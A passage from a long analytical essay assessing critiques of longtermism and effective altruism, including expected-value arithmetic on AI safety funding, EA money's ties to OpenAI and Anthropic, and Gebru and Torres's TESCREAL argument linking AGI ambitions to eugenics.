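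The distinction between a donation and a debt also matters for the data workers. By Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the $420,000 a year that would double the pay of 100 Kenyan labellers would save 420,000 lives if spent on AI safety instead. If the workers are asking for charity, they will lose that comparison. But if OpenAI owes them better pay for dangerous work, it can't settle the debt by giving the money to a good cause, any more than I can skip my rent because I donated to Oxfam. The structural critics would do better to insist on this point than to call longtermists heartless.

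If extinction risk persists, helping people alive today also compares better with reducing that risk. With 100 billion lives at stake, a project would have to cut extinction risk by one in 10,000 to do as much good as preventing the deaths of ten million people. Its backers would have to explain how they could achieve such a large reduction.

### Does the arithmetic misdescribe moral thought?

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary argues that longtermism's whole method is a mistake, which better numbers would not fix. Longtermists measure wellbeing from a detached standpoint, as if they were looking at the universe from outside. Crary thinks injustice can't be seen from that standpoint. For example, to see what is wrong with violence against an Indigenous people, we have to know the history of that violence and how institutions keep it going, and a total of wellbeing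 includes neither. She concludes that we can't work out what is right from any such total, and that the debate over whether extra happy people improve the world is empty.

Crary is right that a wellbeing score leaves out something we need to know. For Sandy, the tenant in Young's story, the score would show that she is miserable and may become homeless. It would be the same if she had lost her flat to a flood instead of an eviction, but only the eviction raises the question of who should change the housing market.

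It doesn't follow that the score is useless. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody, and thought the second would be many times worse. One can agree with him without taking a view from outside the universe, because the second war would also end every culture and leave every shared project unfinished. Crary herself relies on numbers when she condemns longtermists for asking whether global heating would "only" kill billions. Her anger at that question makes sense only if the deaths of billions are worse than the deaths of a few. She can still reasonably deny that a total is enough to decide what we should do.

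Crary's political objection is that longtermism protects existing institutions. She finds that MacAskill's and Ord's books propose only remedies for climate change that leave the economic system alone, such as clean energy and international agreements on emissions. MacAskill and Ord also rank climate change below AI and engineered pathogens because they consider it less likely to kill everyone. Torres similarly criticises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor, for saying in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario". Crary thinks such views suit wealthy donors, who can see themselves as saviours without asking where their money came from.

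Expected value reasoning does not require this. If ownership of AI by a few firms made a permanent dictatorship more likely, that would count in favour of breaking up the firms. MacAskill writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary calls this empty rhetoric because MacAskill then recommends donating to effective charities.

Crary is more persuasive about longtermists' practice than about their logic. The cost of finding an asteroid is much easier to estimate than how far a union of data workers would reduce the chance of tyranny in 200 years, and options without estimates tend to drop out of the comparison. To answer her, longtermists could publish rough estimates for such options and see whether the ranking changes.

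Longtermists may also have to change how they rank climate change among their priorities. Thorstad cites economists who think that medium-sized disasters in the coming decades, such as wars and famines, could reduce the number of future lives by a hundredth to a tenth as much as extinction would, or even more. Such disasters are far more likely than extinction. A longtermist who accepted this would have to spend much more time on the harm that Crary accuses the movement of neglecting.

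### Who fills in the numbers?

Every total in this arithmetic depends on the assumptions of the person calculating it. Counting conscious machines raises Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the number of future lives in an Earth-bound civilisation from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. Bostrom assumes that future lives will be worth living, partly because people commonly think their own are. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, the New Republic's review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, objects that MacAskill wants to entrench good values but says little about whose values they should be.

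The most troubling example is Beckstead's argument, in his 2013 doctoral thesis, that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and economically productive. He later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. The note answers the accusation that he thinks some people matter less in themselves, but his argument never relied on that belief. If nearly all value lies in the far future, a life saved today counts mainly for its later effects, so people who are equals under premise 1 can still have very unequal claims to help.

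A structural critic can add that productivity depends partly on a person's position in society. A chemist in Boston has a laboratory, while an equally clever woman in Nairobi may spend her days labeling a quota of text passages. If donors save the chemist because she is more productive, they treat an effect of inequality as a reason to increase it. I think this is the strongest of the critics' arguments about who does the calculations, because it shows that productivity, which looks like a neutral input, partly reflects existing inequality.

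Longtermists can reply that anybody who plans for the future makes such choices, and that using numbers at least makes those choices open to scrutiny. A minister who announces that nuclear waste is safe without giving any estimates leaves the public much less to argue with. Greaves and MacAskill invite readers to substitute their own estimates. Thorstad did so, and Greaves and MacAskill's institute published the result.

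Openness is valuable, but a moderator in Nairobi can download the paper, disagree with every figure in it and still have no say over grants. Future people have no say either, which is why MacAskill presents longtermism as an extension of the movements for civil rights and women's suffrage. Crary finds the comparison farcical. One difference is that people in the year 3000 can't speak for themselves or correct anyone who misrepresents them, as the suffragettes could, so whoever claims to represent them has unusual freedom to decide what they want.

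How much this matters depends on how much influence longtermists have. *Remarks about longtermism*, another reply to Torres, doubted that a few million dollars from a couple of billionaires showed that longtermists had much success in changing the world. That doubt is harder to maintain now. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions the British government's 2023 summit and more than $600 million that one institute received to work on existential risk from AI. Not all of that concern comes from longtermists, but others are clearly now listening to the people who estimate the risk.

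### AI safety without the far future

Many safety researchers would concede all of this, because they think a 1 per cent chance of AI killing everyone now alive, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths, is reason enough for their work. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* observes that an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, the project of using technology to move beyond human biology.

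A donor also needs to know how many of those 80 million deaths a given sum would prevent. We can apply Greaves and MacAskill's assumption, that $1 billion cuts the risk by one part in 100,000, to different counts of the lives at stake:

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (the restricted estimate) | 1 billion | $1 |
| 100 billion (10% risk in every century) | 1 million | $1,000 |
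| 30 billion (birth rates stay low) | 300,000 | about $3,300 |
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| Mosquito nets, for comparison | 250,000 | $4,000 |

If we count only the living, AI safety costs about three times as much per life saved as mosquito nets. But the table uses a deliberately cautious 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 1 per cent, and the money still prevents one catastrophe in a hundred, the cost falls to $1,250 per life, less than that of mosquito nets. The comparison therefore depends on how probable the catastrophe is and whether safety research works.

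The reply that appeals to present people therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that AI safety needs longtermism. But a safety researcher who relies on it can no longer justify a project by saying that even a minute chance of success would be enough, because a 10⁻⁸ cut in extinction risk is now worth 80 lives. Preventing extinction has to be weighed against reducing malaria and poverty on similar terms. Bostrom reached much the same view in 2003. For people who care only about those who exist or will exist anyway, he wrote, existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", comparable with poverty, hunger and disease.

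If only the living count, Parfit's distinction between a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone also nearly disappears, because the first is 99 per cent as bad as the second. Safety researchers who rely on this argument therefore have little reason to treat extinction as a separate category. They also have good reason to care about an AI-assisted famine or war that humanity would survive.

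The argument can also favour speed. Bostrom pointed out that if advanced technology could greatly extend the lives of people alive today, some of them would die before they could benefit with every year of delay. People who care only about the living would have to weigh those deaths against the risk of catastrophe, whereas a strict longtermist would always choose safety. An AI company could use the same reasoning to resist a pause by claiming that its next model will help cure cancer.

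A foundation that chose its grants by counting 10¹⁴ future people can't use this reply unless it checks that the grants would still look good when it counts only the eight billion people alive today. Some might not. Strong longtermism also depends partly on AI risk, and more than AI safety depends on longtermism. Thorstad argues in his 2026 paper that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about an AI catastrophe make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

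The reply largely answers Torres's objection, because ten million deaths are not negligible in a sum about eight billion people. It does not answer Crary's, because a total of 80 million expected deaths also doesn't show who put those people in danger or whether they agreed to it. The reply also leaves open who estimates the 1 per cent. A labeller in Nairobi is one of the eight billion, but she has no more say in that figure than she had in her quota.

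## The objection to effective altruism's method and money

An effective altruist who doesn't count future people still has to choose between malaria, factory farming and AI. Some critics think effective altruism's method for choosing causes is biased against political change. Others are more concerned about the movement's donors, several of whom have put money into companies trying to build AGI.

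### How effective altruists rank causes

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, multiplies three quantities to estimate how much good an extra dollar would do. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that would disappear if spending on it doubled. Neglectedness measures how little people already spend on it.

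Suppose a disease takes away a million years of healthy life every year, and charities spend $10 million a year fighting it. If doubling that sum would remove 1 per cent of the disease, the extra $10 million would buy 10,000 healthy years at $1,000 each. If charities already spent $1 billion, and doubling it would still remove only 1 per cent, each healthy year would cost $100,000. The disease is therefore a hundred times better as a cause when it is neglected, even though it is equally bad in both cases.

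This reasoning is about the margin, the difference that one more dollar or person makes. MacAskill once used it to compare careers. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives, but someone else would probably have taken the job and saved most of them. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for 40 years to buy mosquito nets could save about 580 people whom nobody else would have saved.

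The ranking depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar achieves less than the last because people take the best opportunities first. The second is how much one kind of good is worth relative to another. On the 80,000 Hours scale, ending extreme poverty scores the same as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The organisation calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and admits that its reasons for them are hard to make explicit. It also takes a longtermist view, so in practice "scale" means importance for future generations. In 2016 its scores made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts, though readers could change the assumptions in a quiz.

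The framework for choosing what to fund came from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that also funds much of the movement's work. It was known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, and its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### The institutional critique

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of a book by MacAskill, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan questioned how this method applies to politics. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to stand for Parliament. He estimated the expected value of her trying at £8 million, based on the resources an average MP controls and the fact that about one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs. Srinivasan asked what the figure would be for becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, which would require putting a probability and a value on a society unlike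 any we know.

She concluded that effective altruism has less to add the more political a problem is, and that it "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it." But halfway through reading the book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity MacAskill endorses that gives cash to poor households. She also accepted that nothing in the movement's principles rules out supporting a revolution.

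Some effective altruists had already noticed this problem. Giving What We Can's *Go Big or Go Home* (2015), published a few months before the review, criticized the movement for rarely distinguishing between marginal and systemic change.

Crary thinks the problem goes deeper. She adopts the term "measurability bias" for the habit of preferring simple actions with quick, countable results over collective efforts to change institutions. She made her case in a 2020 talk, *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, and developed it in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (Crary, 2021). In 2023 she co-edited a book of critical essays with a foreword by Srinivasan.

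Crary's main evidence comes from animal welfare. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, which applies the movement's methods, gave its top two ratings to nine organisations. Eight dealt with farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator said it had more confidence in its estimates of short-term improvements than of long-term change to the system. Crary says the evaluator undervalued groups such as vegan organisations that work through churches and markets in Black neighbourhoods. She adds that some campaigners keep their objections quiet for fear of offending funders.

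The example shows what the evaluator preferred, but not that the other groups would have helped more animals. Crary admits that the welfare reforms might hasten the end of factory farming. The evaluator also called legal and legislative work a high priority, which doesn't fit a simple bias against institutions.

Crary makes the more radical claim that better measurement would not help. She thinks it is confused to judge a movement for social change by its causal effects, because such a movement changes the standards by which people judge. This goes too far, since whether a union wins sick pay is a matter of fact, and a donor can sensibly ask whether her money made that more likely. But Crary has a point about the list of benefits, because workers may only discover what they want to demand once they have begun to meet. A donor who fixes the measure of success in advance may therefore measure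 the wrong thing.

### Mosquito nets or a union

At $4,000 per life, a donor with $400,000 could save 100 people by buying mosquito nets. She could instead pay organisers to build a union for 10,000 data workers in Nairobi who earn $2 an hour. If the union doubled their pay, they would gain about $42 million a year, or $210 million over five years.

If her grant raised the chance of that by five percentage points, the expected gain would be $10.5 million, or $26 for each dollar she gave. If it raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the gain would be $210,000, and she would have done better to give the workers the cash. No trial could establish which figure is right. A newspaper investigation, a court ruling or a shortage of labellers might produce the same pay rise, and the client might then move the work to another country. She must also decide how much extra income for poor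 workers is worth the same as saving a life. If the five-point estimate is right, the union is the better choice if her answer is less than $105,000.

A donor who counts only benefits demonstrated in trials will value the union at zero. The critics are right to attack this, because an unknown effect isn't necessarily zero. But a donor who follows expected value can't assume it is zero either. She has to guess the probability of a benefit, and her ranking depends on that guess.

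The assumption of diminishing returns could also count against the union. Antonin Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, describes two donors, neither of whom can pay for a systemic change alone. Applied to the union, his numbers are as follows:

| | Second donor funds union | Second donor buys nets |
|---|---|---|
| **First donor funds union** | 2 | 0.6 |
| **First donor buys nets** | 0.6 | 1 |

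In this example, a half-funded union campaign achieves nothing, so a donor who expects the other to buy nets should buy nets too. They then get a payoff of 1 instead of the 2 they could have had by funding the campaign together. Broi blames the habit of taking the easiest gains first, which gives donors no reason to ask what they could achieve by pooling their money. He doesn't claim to have found a real project that matches the payoffs in the table. He also concedes that when nobody knows how much money a campaign needs, each extra dollar may still improve its chances less than the one before. A foundation with billions of dollars could also pay for the whole campaign itself.

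Neglectedness should count in the union's favour if few other philanthropists support data workers. A longtermist would still rank preventing extinction above it on scale. AI safety research also scores well on scale, although nobody can isolate its effect either, so measurability bias can't explain why a longtermist passes over the union. The ranking depends on whose benefits count towards scale, and by how much.

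### Can effective altruists support institutional change?

In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), Berkey argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. He says effective altruists should support a reform if it would do the most good, but it is hard to see why anyone should pursue one that will almost certainly fail instead of saving lives. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Berkey said that working for reform would make more sense if millions of others were already committed to it. He borrowed the philosopher Jeff McMahan's analogy of a battlefield doctor, whom nobody blames for treating the wounded when he could be working to end war.

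The analogy works better for a person than for a foundation. A foundation is more like a government, which can pay for both doctors and peace talks, and which we would blame for never considering the talks. Berkey would probably agree, since he told his interviewer that political work and donations are both valuable and may both be morally required.

Effective altruists spend money on existential risk despite a low chance of success, so they should be open to ambitious reforms too. But Berkey also raises a good question for the critics: on what principle could they back an unlikely reform and reject an unlikely project to prevent extinction? The critics could answer that the evidence differs, since unions and labour laws have raised wages many times, whereas nobody can point to an extinction that a charity prevented. But they would then be arguing about probabilities, and so accepting much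 of Berkey's framework.

Berkey defends effective altruism's principles. The movement's record on AI suggests that it doesn't neglect politics in practice either, and it has backed projects that no randomised trial could have supported. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University that advises American policymakers on technology and security. It also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety plans against catastrophic harm, protected whistleblowers and begun work on a public computing cluster. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

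A hostile essay in The New Republic describes how effective altruists and the Trump administration later began fighting over AI safety policy, after the Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". This conflict is hard to reconcile with the claim that the movement always sides with power.

The record supports Berkey's view that effective altruists will pay for political change, but this answers only part of the structural critics' complaint. SB 1047 would mostly have placed duties on the companies that own the largest models without changing who owns them, though its public cluster would have altered that slightly. The bill would not have given a labeller in Nairobi more power over her contract. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) complains that the movement has nothing to offer campaigns for global justice. A large grant to a data workers' union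 would answer that complaint more directly than another safety bill.

### Did the movement's money start a race?

Gebru opened her *WIRED* essay by calling effective altruism an overwhelmingly white and male movement with alarming influence. Its ideology, she wrote, was driving the research agenda in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems, ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'" To turn this into an argument about funding, we need four premises:

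1. People with ties to effective altruism supply much of the money for organisations trying to build AGI.
2. They do so because they hope to make AGI safe.
3. Without their money, there would be less of a race.
4. The systems that come out of the race harm people.

If all four claims are true, money meant for safety has caused harm. The argument doesn't depend on who belongs to the movement, though that may help explain which harms its members notice.

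The cases of the Kenyan labellers and the biased language models give the fourth premise good support. The first premise was largely true of one company, Anthropic, when Gebru wrote. Former OpenAI employees had founded it, and Tallinn led its first investment round of $124 million in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX. FTX therefore supplied about 71 per cent of the $704 million raised in the two years. It was run by an effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of defrauding its customers.

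OpenAI also had ties to the movement. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI says it has received about $130 million in donations in total, so this grant was nearly a quarter of them. Two of the foundation's technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it made the grant. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025. Ties this close could make an outsider wonder how freely each side could criticise the other.

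The grant is also evidence for the second premise, because Open Philanthropy expected most of its benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety.

The third premise is harder to defend, because the movement's money did not start the race to build AGI. DeepMind set out to build it in 2010, a year before effective altruism had a name. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, before the grant. Large companies soon had commercial reasons to compete, and by the end of 2024 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, sixteen times what FTX had invested.

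Effective altruist money may have sped up the AI race. Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and a young company needs its first investors more than its later ones. MacAskill once thought that an altruist who became a banker did no extra harm, because somebody else would otherwise have taken the job. Srinivasan reports that he and his colleagues retreated from this view after seeing good economic reasons to think that such a person adds to the total number of bankers. A safety-minded AI company may likewise add a competitor without replacing a careless one. To confirm this for Anthropic, we would have to know whether its founders would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI and how much it sped up its rivals.

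### Whether longtermism gives AI companies cover

Money can also spread ideas. In the April talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argues that longtermism launders AI companies' reputations on an unprecedented scale by presenting AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project. Musk has said of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." In 2022 he shared Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as probably the most important paper ever written and called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy".

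Crary points out that such praise goes to researchers whose institutes depend on technology fortunes. Tallinn helped found a Cambridge centre for studying existential risk and the Future of Life Institute. The institute received $14 million from Musk and, in 2021, $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

But the same institute organised the 2023 letter that asked AI laboratories to pause. Bostrom's paper put safety far above speed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Crary places near the start of the longtermist story, wants governments to halt AI research. Longtermism does not imply that anyone should build AGI quickly, though an executive can quote the part about a glorious future and leave out the rest. Crary also observes that AI leaders have shifted from worrying about existential risk to enthusiasm during Trump's second term. If they can keep building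 without that worry, they probably never needed longtermism much.

### When influence fails

The best test of the movement's influence came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of a charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nearly all staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

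The episode fits poorly with the idea that effective altruists control the industry. It fits the structural account much better, because the company that supplied the computers and money had more power than the directors who held legal authority.

The movement's ties to Anthropic are now more financial. FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Early investors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz bought when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its later value, but records of who invested don't show who has since sold, so they aren't enough to work out how much people linked to the movement own in 2026. In January 2026, Anthropic's co-founders said they had all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If part of that goes to AI safety groups, those groups will depend on the success of a company they are supposed to watch.

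The conflict of interest could be large. Someone who owns half a per cent of a $400 billion company has a $2 billion stake, so a law that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost them $200 million, perhaps far more than they spend on research into such laws. They might support the law anyway, and accepting that loss would be good evidence of their sincerity.

### What a funding tie can prove

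Donors can shift the balance of opinion in a field through their choice of whom to fund, without anyone lying. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and 70 do not. A worried donor hires 20 of the 30 and 5 of the 70 to study the question full-time. Of the people now working on it, 80 per cent expect a catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent of the original group, so a survey of them would mostly reflect the donor's opinion.

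Funding is therefore a good reason to be careful about agreement among safety researchers, but a poor reason to reject an argument that we can check. Thorstad worked at an institute close to effective altruism when he wrote his criticism of longtermist arithmetic, and his own arithmetic would be just as good whoever had paid for it. The same standard applies to the critics. The Ford Foundation, whose fortune came from cars, was among the first funders of Gebru's institute, but that has no bearing on whether Kenyan labellers deserve better pay.

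Crary says money doesn't reliably indicate good ideas. It doesn't reliably indicate bad ones either, but money matters more when an idea rests on someone's judgement. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe is such a judgement, so readers have to trust the people who consider it reasonable. For estimates like this, it would help to know whether equally expert people with no grants or shares at stake give similar numbers.

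## The TESCREAL argument about eugenics and artificial general intelligence

Donors help to explain how companies could afford to pursue AGI, but Gebru and Torres also want to explain why anyone wanted to build it. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in *First Monday* in April 2024, traces that wish back to eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by influencing who has children. In DAIR's introduction to the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

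TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies. Most of the dates below come from *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's online guide to the paper.

| Ideology | Main idea | Early landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived, and eventually more than human | Julian Huxley's essay, 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, with help from free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
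| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon overtake us and transform the world | Singularity Institute, 2000 |
| Cosmism (modern) | Our descendants, including conscious machines, should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and many who try conclude that AI matters most | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
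| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning should decide how we do good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | The word, 2017 |

The acronym began as shorthand. At the Truthdig event, Torres explained that Bostrom alone had ties to nearly all seven ideologies, and that listing such ties for every person had made the paper unmanageable. Gebru said they could never get to the point. But Gebru and Torres also make a claim that can be true or false, which is that the seven ideologies belong together and drive the race to build AGI.

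### Why Gebru and Torres treat them as one bundle

Gebru and Torres begin by tracing the TESCREAL ideologies back to eugenics. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. California sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany took its programme as a model. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, popularised the word "transhumanism". Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that Gebru and Torres see two waves of eugenics. The first was an attempt to change a population over many generations by controlling who had children. The second, which includes transhumanism, is meant to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technology. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanists,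 and the later ideologies developed partly around former Extropians.

Many leading figures belong to several of the movements. Bostrom took part in Extropianism, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped to found longtermism. Yudkowsky was also an Extropian and later founded the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. Gebru says members of the groups attend the same conferences, and the groups share donors such as Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel.

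The movements also have similar hopes and fears. Torres divides the bundle into accelerationists and doomers. Both groups imagine people becoming digital, living forever and settling space, but they disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. The Social Science Research Council describes a similar pattern of upheaval followed by paradise in stories about AI, and compares it with Judeo-Christian beliefs.

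The last ground for the argument is an attitude to intelligence. Gebru and Torres regard Charles Murray's work as scientific racism, and point out that several leading figures have cited him. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children than others. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried out a measure of people's expected value called PELTIV. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn any. Globaia adds that the measure gave low value to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest value to those working on AI.

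These grounds fit some of the seven much better than others. Extropianism is a kind of transhumanism, but effective altruism owes at least as much to Singer's drowning child argument as to transhumanism, and its founders started with global poverty. Gebru conceded at the event that the "REAL" part of the acronym (rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) need not be transhumanist. She thinks all seven share the wish to maximise some kind of utility.

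Leaders' affiliations are also a poor guide to those of ordinary members. If 20 famous people each belong to four movements and 10,000 unknown people each belong to one, a list of the famous names will make the movements look far more unified than they are. RU Sirius, a writer with long ties to transhumanism, interviewed Torres about whether many people accept the whole TESCREAL bundle and planned to poll readers of the magazine *Mindplex*. A survey is the right way to find out how many do, though *Mindplex* readers are hardly typical of effective altruists.

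### From Galton to the chatbot

The paper's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Modern transhumanism descends from twentieth-century eugenics.
2. The aim of building AGI descends from transhumanism.
3. The eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survived along the way.
4. The systems that come from pursuing AGI harm marginalised groups and centralise power.
5. So the race to build AGI carries on the harm of eugenics, even when its leaders talk of benefiting humanity.

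Each step of the argument needs its own kind of evidence. Old letters and membership lists can establish descent from eugenics, but they aren't evidence of what an engineer at OpenAI believes now, and her beliefs aren't evidence of whether a chatbot hurts anyone.

**Huxley and the transhumanists.** An article from the University of Fribourg confirms that Huxley promoted eugenics even after the Second World War. That doesn't make everything he helped to found eugenic. He was also the first head of UNESCO and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund, and conserving wildlife isn't eugenics. But eugenics was part of the transhumanism he helped to start, since in his 1957 essay he expected humanity to transcend itself by controlling "the mechanisms of heredity".

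Huxley's influence on the modern movement is less certain. The Extropy Institute opened 31 years after his essay, and its founders' use of the word "transhumanism" doesn't prove that they got their ideas from him. But they shared his wish to raise human capacities, above all intelligence.

The greatest difference between transhumanism and earlier eugenics is coercion. California sterilised people without their consent, whereas transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements. Torres replies that this "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice, and it easily could. If nearly all parents selected embryos for high intelligence, schools might cut their help for slow learners, and insurers might refuse to cover conditions that parents could have avoided. A family that declined would suffer for it, although nobody had forced them. This is structural injustice in Young's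 sense, and the objection does not depend on transhumanism's historical link to eugenics through Huxley.

The ambition to build a machine with human abilities is older than Huxley's essay, so transhumanism can't be its only source. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the ambition back at least to the 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field.

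Transhumanists did have a large part in reviving the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted what he called "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity. Gebru said she had expected a subtle connection with eugenics and was surprised by how direct it was. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. His co-founder Demis Hassabis secured money from Thiel after approaching him at Thiel's mansion following the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected such machines.

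DeepMind's success depended on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, and Gebru acknowledges that two of the method's pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were not in the TESCREAL bundle. Companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to want AGI. OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms people "at most economically valuable work", and an investor who hopes to save on wages can want that without any interest in posthumans. Ideology helps explain why someone would put money into DeepMind in 2010, but it explains much less about why Microsoft and Google spend so heavily now.

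Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI may not see how close they are to these movements, and that not everyone who shares the goal holds the views. But they maintain that the ideologies still drive the race to build AGI. We could test this claim by looking at companies whose founders and investors had no ties to the TESCREAL ideologies. If those companies pursue AGI just as eagerly, the race no longer depends on the ideologies, even if they started it.

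Some of the most shocking evidence for the TESCREAL argument dates from 1996, when leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence on their mailing list. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) describes finding an email that Bostrom wrote that year as a 23-year-old student. Bostrom apologised for it in January 2023. These messages are good evidence of some founders' prejudices at the time, but they don't show what their successors believe.

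Torres said at the event that once you look for discriminatory attitudes in the bundle, they "pop up everywhere". Searching this way risks making rare attitudes look common. If a community has written a million posts and one in a thousand is bigoted, a critic can fill a book with 1,000 genuine quotations. To show that such attitudes are unusually common, Gebru and Torres would have to compare the movements' members with similar people outside them, such as other engineers or philosophers.

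PELTIV is better evidence than a quotation, because an organisation tried to use it on real people, long after the Extropian mailing list. But it doesn't prove descent from eugenics. IQ tests are familiar far beyond transhumanism, so its creators could have picked up their respect for IQ almost anywhere. Torres also cites Singer, who defended infanticide for some disabled babies in a 1980s book. Disabled people have good reason to object to Singer's view, but he could likewise have reached it through utilitarian philosophy, without Huxley's influence.

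The harms to Kenyan labellers and from biased language models are real, but it is harder to show that eugenic attitudes caused them. Software built for one narrow task can also be biased, as the face-analysis audit showed.

Gebru and Torres's best explanation, which doesn't involve prejudice, is that engineers test a product against the job it has to do, and a system that is supposed to do everything has no such job. In 2022 Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had made the model produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. General systems also need more data than their makers can inspect. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train popular image generators, went offline in December 2023 after an investigation found child sexual abuse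 material in it. These failures support the paper's demand for systems with a defined task, but a company with purely commercial motives could have made the same mistakes.

Belief in a general system seems to have hurt Lesan AI, a start-up that makes translation software for Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer reported that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. According to Globaia, the large models perform poorly in those languages. If so, investors moved money from a small company to larger ones because they believed the promise of a machine that could do everything, before the machine could do the work. They could believe that promise without sharing anyone's views about race or IQ.

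### When the origin of an idea matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. Galton developed the statistical idea of correlation as well as eugenics, but it isn't wrong for researchers who audit AI for bias to use correlation. Likewise, the claim that AGI could cure diseases should be judged by the evidence about AGI and diseases.

Critics of Gebru and Torres can trace their argument to older ideas too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces what Gebru and Torres say about the bundle to earlier arguments over determinism and Christian postmillennialism, the belief that a golden age will come before Christ's return. Even if the post is right about that history, Gebru and Torres could still be right about AGI.

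The origin of a claim bears on its truth when the claim rests on somebody's judgement, as estimates of AI risk do. An executive might promise that AGI will end poverty because he took the idea from his friends at twenty and never examined it. His promise could still come true, but it gives us hardly any reason to expect the end of poverty.

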